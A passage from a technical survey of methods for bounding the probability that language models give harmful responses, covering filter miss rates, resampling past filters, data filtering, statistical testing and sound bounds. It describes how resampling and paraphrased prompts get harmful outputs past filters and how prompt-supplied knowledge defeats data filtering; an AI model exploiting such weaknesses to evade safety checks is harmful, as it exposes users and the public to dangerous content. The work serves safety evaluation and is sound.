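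To correct the distortion, the method estimates Z, the total probability of the allowed tokens at that step. Z is 0.1 after the mosquito opening and 1 after the wheat opening. Weighting the two openings by these values gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. After rescaling, the probabilities are 9.1% and 90.9%, the same as under rejection sampling.

To estimate Z, sampling continues until a second token passes. The estimate is (1 − p)/(1 + n), where p is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first token passes and n is the total number of rejections. After the mosquito opening, the estimate is 0.05 with probability 90%, 0.5 with probability 9% and 1 with probability 1%. The average is 0.045 + 0.045 + 0.01 = 0.1, the true value of Z. Sequential Monte Carlo then develops several partial responses in parallel, copying those with high weights and dropping those with low ones.

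Lipkin and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3.1 8B models on five tasks. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

| Task | No rule | Rule at each token | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.530 | 0.569 | 0.608 |
| Structured data (JSON) | 0.683 | 0.781 | 0.903 |
| Inferring goals | 0.032 | 0.180 | 0.528 |
| Designing molecules | 0.150 | 0.568 | 0.568 |
| Matching patterns | 0.570 | 0.993 | 0.990 |

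On pattern matching, ordinary masking took 6.9 seconds per example and the new method without correction took 0.13 seconds, about 50 times faster. The correction is exact only in the limit of many parallel responses, and these runs used five.

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) keeps the distribution exact while using information from partial responses. Its algorithm stores every opening it finds invalid and excludes it from later draws. In one example, the only valid outputs are sums of zeros and ones, and the model writes "0++". A simpler algorithm that removes only this opening eliminates 9% of the model's probability. The paper's algorithm also removes the other invalid tokens at each position, for a total of about 64%. In tests on program inputs, the simpler algorithm still rejected more than 99% of draws after 1,000 samples in some cases,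 while the paper's algorithm had reduced rejections to between 70% and 95% after 100 samples.

All these token-level methods need a quick test of whether an unfinished response has already broken the rule. Grammars and lists of banned strings provide one, but there is usually no such test for harm, because the same opening can lead to a warning or to instructions. A safety filter therefore generally has to check the whole response.

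### Removing tokens because they are rare

Top-p truncation, also called nucleus sampling, sets many token probabilities to zero regardless of harm. Suppose the next token begins a refusal with probability 60%, a harmful answer with probability 35% and a safe, useful answer with probability 5%. With p = 0.9, the sampler keeps the first two options, which total 95%, and drops the third. After rescaling, the harmful opening has a probability of 36.8% and the useful one can no longer be sampled.

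Truncation can remove harmful responses that training has already made unlikely. If training has reduced the probability of a harmful opening to 0.000046%, top-p sampling with p = 0.99 will normally cut it, making its probability on that prompt exactly zero. But the same opening can survive truncation if a differently worded prompt raises its probability to 5%. Kim, Thonet and colleagues avoided both top-k and top-p in their first experiment because these methods distort the model's distribution.

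### What an imperfect filter lets through

Real filters make mistakes. Let h be the probability that the model's response is harmful and m the share of harmful responses that the filter misses. If the system sends a fixed refusal whenever the filter flags a response, it releases a harmful response with probability h × m, which is zero only if h or m is zero. For example, a filter that misses 1% of harmful responses reduces their rate from one in 10,000 to one in a million.

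Drawing again after a failure gives the model more chances to get a harmful response past the filter. If the filter never rejects a safe response and the number of draws is unlimited, the probability of releasing harm is

hm / (hm + 1 − h)

When h is one in 10,000, this is still about one in a million. The same filter gives very different results on a prompt with h = 99%.

| Maximum draws | Harmful | Safe answer | Fixed refusal |
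|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 9.2% | 81.8% |
| 100 | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Unlimited | 49.7% | 50.3% | 0 |

Extra draws use more computation, and if the check is imperfect, they also raise the probability of releasing a harmful response. On this prompt, a filter that catches 99% of harmful responses still releases one about half the time if drawing continues until a response passes. A developer who cares most about safety should refuse after the first failed check, or after very few.

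The miss rate also depends on how the developer trained the model. After training with a very large penalty, almost all the harmful responses that remain are ones the judge missed. If the filter uses the same judge, it will pass nearly all of them, so its miss rate on the trained model is close to 100% even if it was 1% on the reference model. Shared mistakes also limit how much a second filter helps. Two filters that each miss 1% of harmful responses would together miss one in 10,000 if their mistakes were independent, but would still miss 1% if they both missed the same responses.

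The average miss rate is even less informative when some users are attackers. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a simple bound. If attackers account for one use in 1,000 and get a harmful response past the filter half the time, at least one use in 2,000 ends in harm, however accurate the filter is on everyone else.

### The claim that limited filters always leave harm

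A stronger objection is that a filter with limited resources can never bring the probability of harm to zero. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue for this in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, using four theorems and experiments. They assume a fixed rule for harm and a training method that leaves every response the base model can produce with a positive probability. The filter may make at most q queries per prompt, where a query can be a sampled response, a log-probability or a statistical estimate.

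Their main proposition is that for every q there is a positive number c_q such that any filter of this kind leaves a probability of harm of at least c_q. As stated, this is false. A filter that always returns the same safe refusal, without querying the model, has zero probability of harm. So does a filter that draws up to q responses, checks each one perfectly, and returns a fixed safe refusal if none passes.

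The proposition becomes true if the filter has to release one of the q responses it draws. It must then release a harmful response whenever all q are harmful, which has probability h^q on a given prompt. For h = 1% and q = 4, this is one in 100 million. For h = 99% and q = 64, it is 53%. This minimum probability of releasing a harmful response is above zero for any fixed q, but it falls toward zero as q grows unless every response to some prompt is harmful.

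The first theorem holds for the model before filtering. It extends support preservation to any training that multiplies the probability of each harmful response by a positive factor.

The second theorem assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It states that, for certain constructed models whose harmful responses depend on a secret key, the output of any efficient filter stays at least a fixed distance from the ideal filtered distribution. According to the proof sketch, an efficient filter that came closer would have to distinguish the key's pattern from random noise, which that assumption rules out. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, had already shown that some constructed models have no efficient output filter, while noting that filtering is trivial where harm is easy to judge.

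But distance from the ideal distribution does not imply harm. A filter that always refuses is very far from that distribution and perfectly safe. The second theorem therefore does not rule out hard guarantees. At most, it shows that for some models no efficient filter can both block all harmful responses and keep all safe ones in their right proportions.

The third theorem claims that, for some kinds of harm, a filter limited to statistical estimates leaves a probability of harm at least proportional to d/m, where d measures how complicated the harmful set can be and m is the number of queries. The proof sketch describes situations that give nearly the same answers to m queries but differ in which responses are harmful. It then derives an error in terms of m/d instead of d/m, without explaining the difference. Even if d/m is correct, the bound shrinks toward zero as the number of queries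 increases, and the filter that always refuses is again a counterexample. The fourth theorem only combines the other three.

In the experiments, filters drew up to 64 responses per prompt from several models and chose one. The prompts came from cybersecurity scenarios and PKU-SafeRLHF. These are the rates of harmful output with the filter that chose by a keyword-based risk score:

| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
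|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70B) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Dutt and colleagues interpret the slowing decline as a harm floor, but every rate was still falling at 64 queries. The remaining harm has two likely explanations, which the experiment does not separate. Nearly all the responses to some prompts may have been harmful, in which case a fixed refusal would have solved the problem. The risk score may also have failed to pick out safe responses to other prompts, where a better check would have helped. The harm labels came from a keyword-based rule rather than human judgment, a limitation the team acknowledges. The results are good evidence that choosing the least suspicious of several responses is a weak safeguard, but they don't show that filters in general must let some harmful responses through.

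### When an exact filter exists

Amer and colleagues state the limits of filtering more precisely. They call a filter sound if it blocks every forbidden output, and exact if it also passes every permitted one. A filter that blocks everything is therefore sound. For a model that can produce any finite string, an exact filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide for every string whether the rule forbids it. The main idea of the proof is that an exact filter would itself be such an algorithm.

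A filter can enforce a list of banned phrases exactly, but no filter can block all and only the programs that would ever perform a harmful action. Such a filter would have to solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no algorithm can do. A filter that blocks every harmful program must also block infinitely many harmless ones. But if the developer can list the harmful actions, a monitor that sees every action and can stop it enforces the rule exactly while the program runs. For a model that acts through tools, guaranteeing that a forbidden action never happens may therefore be easier than recognizing every text that would lead to it.

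Real models have a maximum response length, so the set of possible responses is finite and an exact filter exists in principle for any fixed rule. It could be a complete list of the forbidden responses. The existence proof does not show how to build such a filter or how much computation it would need.

A sound filter also doesn't have to refuse often. For any distribution of outputs, a finite list of strings covers all but a tiny part of the probability. A filter that passes only the permitted strings on that list is sound and rarely blocks anything harmless. A bank could use the same idea to restrict an assistant to a few thousand approved answers, which would give it a hard guarantee if the people who approved them made no mistakes.

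### Filtering the reference model's training data

A developer can also try to keep harmful responses out of the reference model by removing harmful examples from its training data. Tilting cannot produce a response that the reference model could never give. But a softmax model gives some probability even to strings unlike anything in its training data, so removing these examples lowers the probability of a harmful response without making it zero.

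Dividing the reference odds of harm by a factor F has the same effect on the optimal policy's harm as raising the penalty C by β ln F. For example, if data filtering divides these odds by 10,000, it has the same effect as raising C by 0.92 at β = 0.1.

The gain can be much larger when a response requires knowledge that the model no longer has. Suppose a set of instructions contains 50 technical tokens, and without the relevant data the model gives each one a probability of 1% instead of 50%. The probability of the whole text falls by a factor of 50⁵⁰, or about 10⁸⁵. The total probability of harm may fall by much less, because other harmful texts may remain much likelier.

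O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested data filtering on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Their strongest filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. A milder version used a classifier to restore some harmless documents in the final phase. The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed topics, with no observed loss of other abilities. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about these topics, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training.

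In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents from the training data, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering slowed learning about medicine by a factor of 7,000 in computing power for their largest models, and the effect grew with model size. Even so large a slowdown implies that enough training would bring the ability back. Developers could still train the filtered models to behave as intended on medical questions, so removing the knowledge need not remove suitable responses such as refusals.

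Filtering out toxic language has had mixed results. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) found that training on detoxified text made toxic words significantly rarer, but the model also wrote shorter responses and sometimes none at all. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) trained models on mixtures of clean web text and posts from the forum 4chan. Adding toxic data made the base model more toxic, but up to a point it made the model less toxic after the researchers steered it away from toxicity. The model's internal representation of toxicity also became easier to detect, which may explain why steering worked better. Toxic language may be a poor target for data filtering because a model can assemble an insult from ordinary words, whereas it can't easily work out a laboratory method that is missing from its training data.

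Users can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, for example through a search tool, and O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information provided this way. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text helped, but none of the defenses they tested withstood an attack that combined further training with information in the prompt.

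## Checking a claim that harmful responses are impossible

Suppose a vendor claims that its assistant cannot give instructions for making a weapon. A buyer should first ask which responses the claim rules out, and who or what decides whether a response is one of them. The buyer should then ask which prompts the claim covers, and after that whether it is about an ideal optimum, the trained weights or the whole system. The last question is which of the claim's assumptions anyone has tested. This order saves work because, for example, a buyer who learns that the claim depends on a filter will know not to test the weights alone.

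### Reading the claim

A rule is definite enough if everyone who applies it to the same response must reach the same verdict. "Any response that this classifier scores above 0.5" meets that standard, but the claim then covers only the harm that the classifier detects, and the result depends on the cutoff. In *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), raising a toxicity classifier's cutoff from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of prompts classed as risky for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201, out of 318.

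The judge also has to read the final answer, because checking only the model's reasoning can miss the harm. Wadhwa and colleagues studied two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They looked at cases where the code drafted in the reasoning passed a security check. In 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other, the final answer still had more than a 10% chance of failing the same check. In the cases they inspected, the draft had stopped before the insecure line.

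The prompt is everything the model reads, including the developer's instructions, earlier turns, retrieved documents and any opening that an attacker writes for the model's response. Nobody can test every possible prompt, so a claim about all of them needs a proof, although a random sample can support a claim about prompts from a stated distribution.

Kim and colleagues prove that SafeDPO's ideal optimum gives harmful responses zero probability, a result that is easy to mistake for one about trained models. In conference slides, they also describe near-perfect safety of about 100%, which they measured in trained models on test prompts.

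Whether a bound can be proved also depends on the sampler. With ordinary sampling, Wadhwa and colleagues could prove for 53 of 300 prompts that Qwen3-4B had at most a 10% chance of producing insecure code. When the model always chose the most likely token, they could prove this for 215 prompts. Most of the additional prompts had been undecided under ordinary sampling.

Ji and colleagues introduce InferenceGuard as safe "almost surely, i.e., with a probability approaching one", but in probability theory "almost surely" means with probability exactly one. A probability that approaches one without reaching it leaves some chance of harm at every stage.

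A random sample can support an assumption about an average. It can refute an assumption about every prompt, such as SafeDPO's minimum probability of a safe response, but it cannot confirm one.

### What clean tests can prove

If a system fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

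p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for questions that a model never answers correctly.

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% |
| 3 million | One in a million |
| 3 billion | One in a billion |

The upper confidence limit on the rate of harmful responses stays above zero no matter how many trials produce none. A single harmful response in 200 trials refutes the claim of impossibility and raises the limit from 1.5% to about 2.35%.

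The formula assumes that the tester fixes the number of trials in advance and draws them from the same distribution that the claim covers. A developer who patches the model after each failure and reruns the same 200 prompts may eventually get a clean run, regardless of the failure rate on other prompts. The limit also applies only to failures that the judge detects. If the judge misses half of all harmful responses, three million clean trials support a limit of two in a million instead of one in a million.

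### Why a few prompts say little about the rest

If a tester draws three million responses to a single prompt, the results support a claim about that prompt only. To support a broader claim, the tester can draw one response to each of three million prompts, but that claim still covers only the distribution the prompts were sampled from.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. It compared one response per request, generated by always choosing the most likely token, with 10,000 sampled responses.

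| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one response each | With 10,000 responses each |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Part of the increase may come from the automated judge. If it wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response for 63% of requests that received only safe responses. The differences between the models suggest that most of the increase is real for the weaker ones, but the figures for Phi-4 and Olmo-3 are reliable only if the judge's false alarm rate is very low.

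Small changes in wording had a large effect on the probability of a harmful response. The team had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. They estimated that Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million probability of responding harmfully to "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?", but a 19% probability for "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?" A tester could easily draw a million harmless responses to the first question and still not know that the second often produces harmful ones. The comparison uses the paraphrase most likely to produce a harmful response out of 25, so it shows how large the effect can be rather than its typical size.

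To estimate such small probabilities, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful responses. They sampled from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful response by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. A response that the unsafe version gives 1,000 times as often as the original does therefore counts as one thousandth of a response. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

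The result is an estimate, not a bound. If the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harm that the original model can produce, a limited sample will usually miss it and the estimate will be too low. The team also checked the method against 10,000 ordinary samples, which are too few to confirm a probability as low as one in a million.

Estimates for many prompts can help predict the worst one. If F is the share of prompts whose probability of harm is at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. If 1% of prompts exceed the threshold, that chance is 63% for 100 new prompts and nearly 100% for 1,000. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their paraphrased requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. However, they split the paraphrases at random, so different wordings of the same request could appear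 in both parts, and the experiment doesn't show that the method can predict the effect of an unfamiliar kind of prompt.

### A lower bound without sampling error

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates a sound lower bound on the probability of harm for a given prompt and judge. "Sound" means that the bound is certain to be correct. It has no confidence level because it comes from the model's own probabilities instead of a sample.

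The method treats all possible responses as a tree in which each branch adds a token. It assumes that once a partial response is harmful, no continuation can make it harmless. Suppose a model opens with "Sure" 1% of the time, and in 20% of those cases the next word is forbidden. The total probability of harm is then at least 0.2%. Each further harmful branch raises this bound.

The tree is far too large to search completely, so the algorithm searches where harm is likely. It starts with 64 harmful and 64 harmless example responses, and uses the difference between the model's average internal states for the two groups as a direction associated with harm. At each step, it extends the unfinished response with the highest score, which is the response's probability multiplied by a measure of how closely its internal states match that direction. A bonus for short responses keeps the search from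 abandoning unpromising openings too early. The algorithm uses half of its computing budget for this search and the other half to complete the most promising responses with the most likely next tokens. If the direction is wrong, the search finds less harm, but the bound is still correct.

Nazeri and colleagues ran seven experiments with responses of up to 128 tokens and a budget of about 1,000 tokens per setting. They also sampled ordinary responses with the same budget and calculated a 95% confidence interval. The results below are for temperature 1, with the 20 most likely tokens considered at each step.

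| Model | Subject of the prompt | Harmful share of sampled responses | Sound lower bound | Upper limit from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Nitroglycerin | 0 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Nitroglycerin | 0 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Hacking Wi-Fi | 0 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Robbing a bank | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Nitroglycerin | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8% |
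| Llama 3.1 8B | Robbing a bank | 2.5% | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 13.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hacking Wi-Fi | 10% | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 23.5% |

In the first five rows, the search found harmful responses that sampling had missed. In the Phi-4 experiment, the search found that a rare and apparently meaningless token, "IAA", could lead to a harmful response. A developer could use such examples for further training.

The last two rows are less encouraging. For the Wi-Fi prompt, sampling alone supports a lower limit of 2.7% with 95% confidence, while the sound bound is nearly 50 trillion times lower. The search evidently missed almost all of the probability of harm, so a tiny sound bound is no evidence that harm is rare. We also don't need the bound to know that the probability is above zero, since these models use a softmax. The bound is useful mainly because it comes with a specific harmful response.

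The upper limits are high because the thousand-token budget allowed only about a dozen Phi-4 responses. The limits come from ordinary sampling, so they hold with 95% confidence, not certainty. The method provides no sound upper bound, so it can prove that a model is unsafe on a prompt but never that it is safe.

Each result covers one prompt, one judge and one set of sampler settings. For Llama 3.2 3B and the nitroglycerin prompt, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 reduced the bound by a factor of about a trillion. The judge was generally a list of words, such as "gun" and "tunnel" for one of the bank prompts, so a refusal that mentioned guns would count as harmful. A word list satisfies the assumption that harm is permanent, because later text cannot remove a word, but a judge that evaluates meaning may not satisfy it.

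Each experiment, including all the temperatures and other settings, took about an hour on an NVIDIA H100 data-center GPU. Nazeri and colleagues list the size of the tree as a limitation and add that the direction associated with harm may be less useful in larger models.

### Bounds from above as well

A proof of safety needs a sound upper bound on the probability of harm, which Wadhwa and colleagues calculate with BEAVER. Their algorithm searches the same kind of tree but always extends the most probable unfinished response, whether or not it looks harmful. It also tracks the probability it has not yet explored. If it has found safe responses with a total probability of 70% and harmful ones with a total of 5%, the remaining 25% could turn out either way, so the probability of harm is between 5% and 30%.

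The study tested whether five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters would leak email addresses, write insecure code or produce toxic text. Each task used 300 prompts, which combined ordinary requests with adversarial instructions. A prompt counted as risky if the probability of harm was provably above 10% and safe if it was provably at most 10%. A safe prompt could therefore still produce harm, so this standard is much weaker than showing that harmful responses are impossible.

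Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own implementation of the method from Nazeri and colleagues. With the same budget, it found fewer risky prompts than BEAVER in every comparison. On 50 toxicity prompts for Gemma-3-12B, for example, it found 20 and BEAVER found 47. Wadhwa and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, but it is unsurprising that a method for finding rare harm does worse at finding common harm.

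Sound upper bounds are expensive to tighten. BEAVER stops when no unfinished response has a probability above a chosen tolerance. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on insecure code, with responses of at most 32 tokens:

| Tolerance | Average gap between the bounds | Model evaluations per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 39 percentage points | 219 |
| 0.001 | 25 percentage points | 1,161 |
| 0.0001 | 15 percentage points | 6,126 |

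Each tenfold reduction in tolerance narrowed the gap by nearly 40% and required more than five times as much work. If this continued, a gap of one in a million would take about 25 more reductions, too many to be practical. The method can show that a model is too risky, or that harm is not common, but it cannot establish the very low rates that the formula for the penalty C implies.

BEAVER can also support claims about a distribution of prompts. The team drew its 300 prompts at random, so the share of risky prompts in the distribution has an ordinary confidence interval. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of prompts in the email distribution were risky for each of the five models.

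### Responses that only seem to disappear

A response can stop appearing in tests while remaining in the model's support. Wu and colleagues studied this with correct answers instead of harmful ones, in models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They define a model's empirical support as the set of questions for which at least one of a fixed number of sampled responses is correct, but a model's mathematical support does not depend on sampling.

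On a set of dice problems, one starting model solved none of the questions with four attempts at each, but solved all of them with 8,192 attempts at each. A tester who stopped at four would have concluded that the model could not solve them.

In six comparisons of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the trained model still solved 93–99% of the questions that the starting model had solved. Losses nevertheless outnumbered gains every time. One of the smaller models lost 175 questions and gained 48. On a task that involved counting legs, training helped with a few attempts and hurt with many:

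| Attempts per question | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 28% |
| 8 | 14% | 30% |
| 128 | 30% | 30% |
| 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

The trained model made no progress after the second attempt. This doesn't establish a hard limit, because 1,024 failures on a question are compatible with a success rate of up to 0.29% at 95% confidence. Chance explains some of the losses, since a model that succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average will fail all 1,024 about 37% of the time. But chance alone would produce gains about as often as losses.

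The sampler may explain others. Wu and colleagues used top-p sampling with p = 0.95. If a correct answer needs a token that this setting removes, it will never appear, no matter how many attempts are made, even though the model gives it a positive probability. A different sampler setting could allow it to appear.

A tester who has the weights can also calculate the probability of a given response directly. Wu and colleagues did something similar when they measured the perplexity of solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probability per token. On competition problems that only the starting model solved, training raised the perplexity of these solutions from 1.70 to 2.12. For a solution of 1,000 tokens, that increase would reduce the probability by a factor of about 10⁹⁶. Sampling would never produce such a solution in practice, but its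 probability would still be positive.

Training that reached the tilted solution exactly would not have caused these losses. Wu and colleagues prove that if correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the tilted solution multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which is at least 1. The observed losses must therefore come from training departing from that solution, from chance, or from an unreliable check of the answers. So a tester should measure harm in the trained model instead of calculating it from the tilted solution.

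### The checks applied to four methods

Three of the following theorems describe an ideal optimum, and GUARD's guarantee covers a model together with its filter, so none of them is about trained weights alone.

| Method | What it proves | About which object | Who or what decides | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical embedding | Every optimal policy is ethical if the ethical weight is large enough | The ideal optimum of a finite decision process | The designer's ethical rewards | An ethical policy exists, and there is no KL penalty |
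| SafeDPO | Unsafe responses have probability zero | The ideal optimum, as the penalty grows without bound | Safety labels on the training data | Safe responses have at least a fixed reference probability on every prompt |
| InferenceGuard | The response stays within its safety budget with probability one | An optimal policy for the search problem, not the limited search itself | A safety-cost function | Costs are never negative, and some policy has a finite expected cost |
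| GUARD | Every released response passes the check | The whole system, with its filter | The check | The system releases nothing unchecked, and passing the check means a response is safe |
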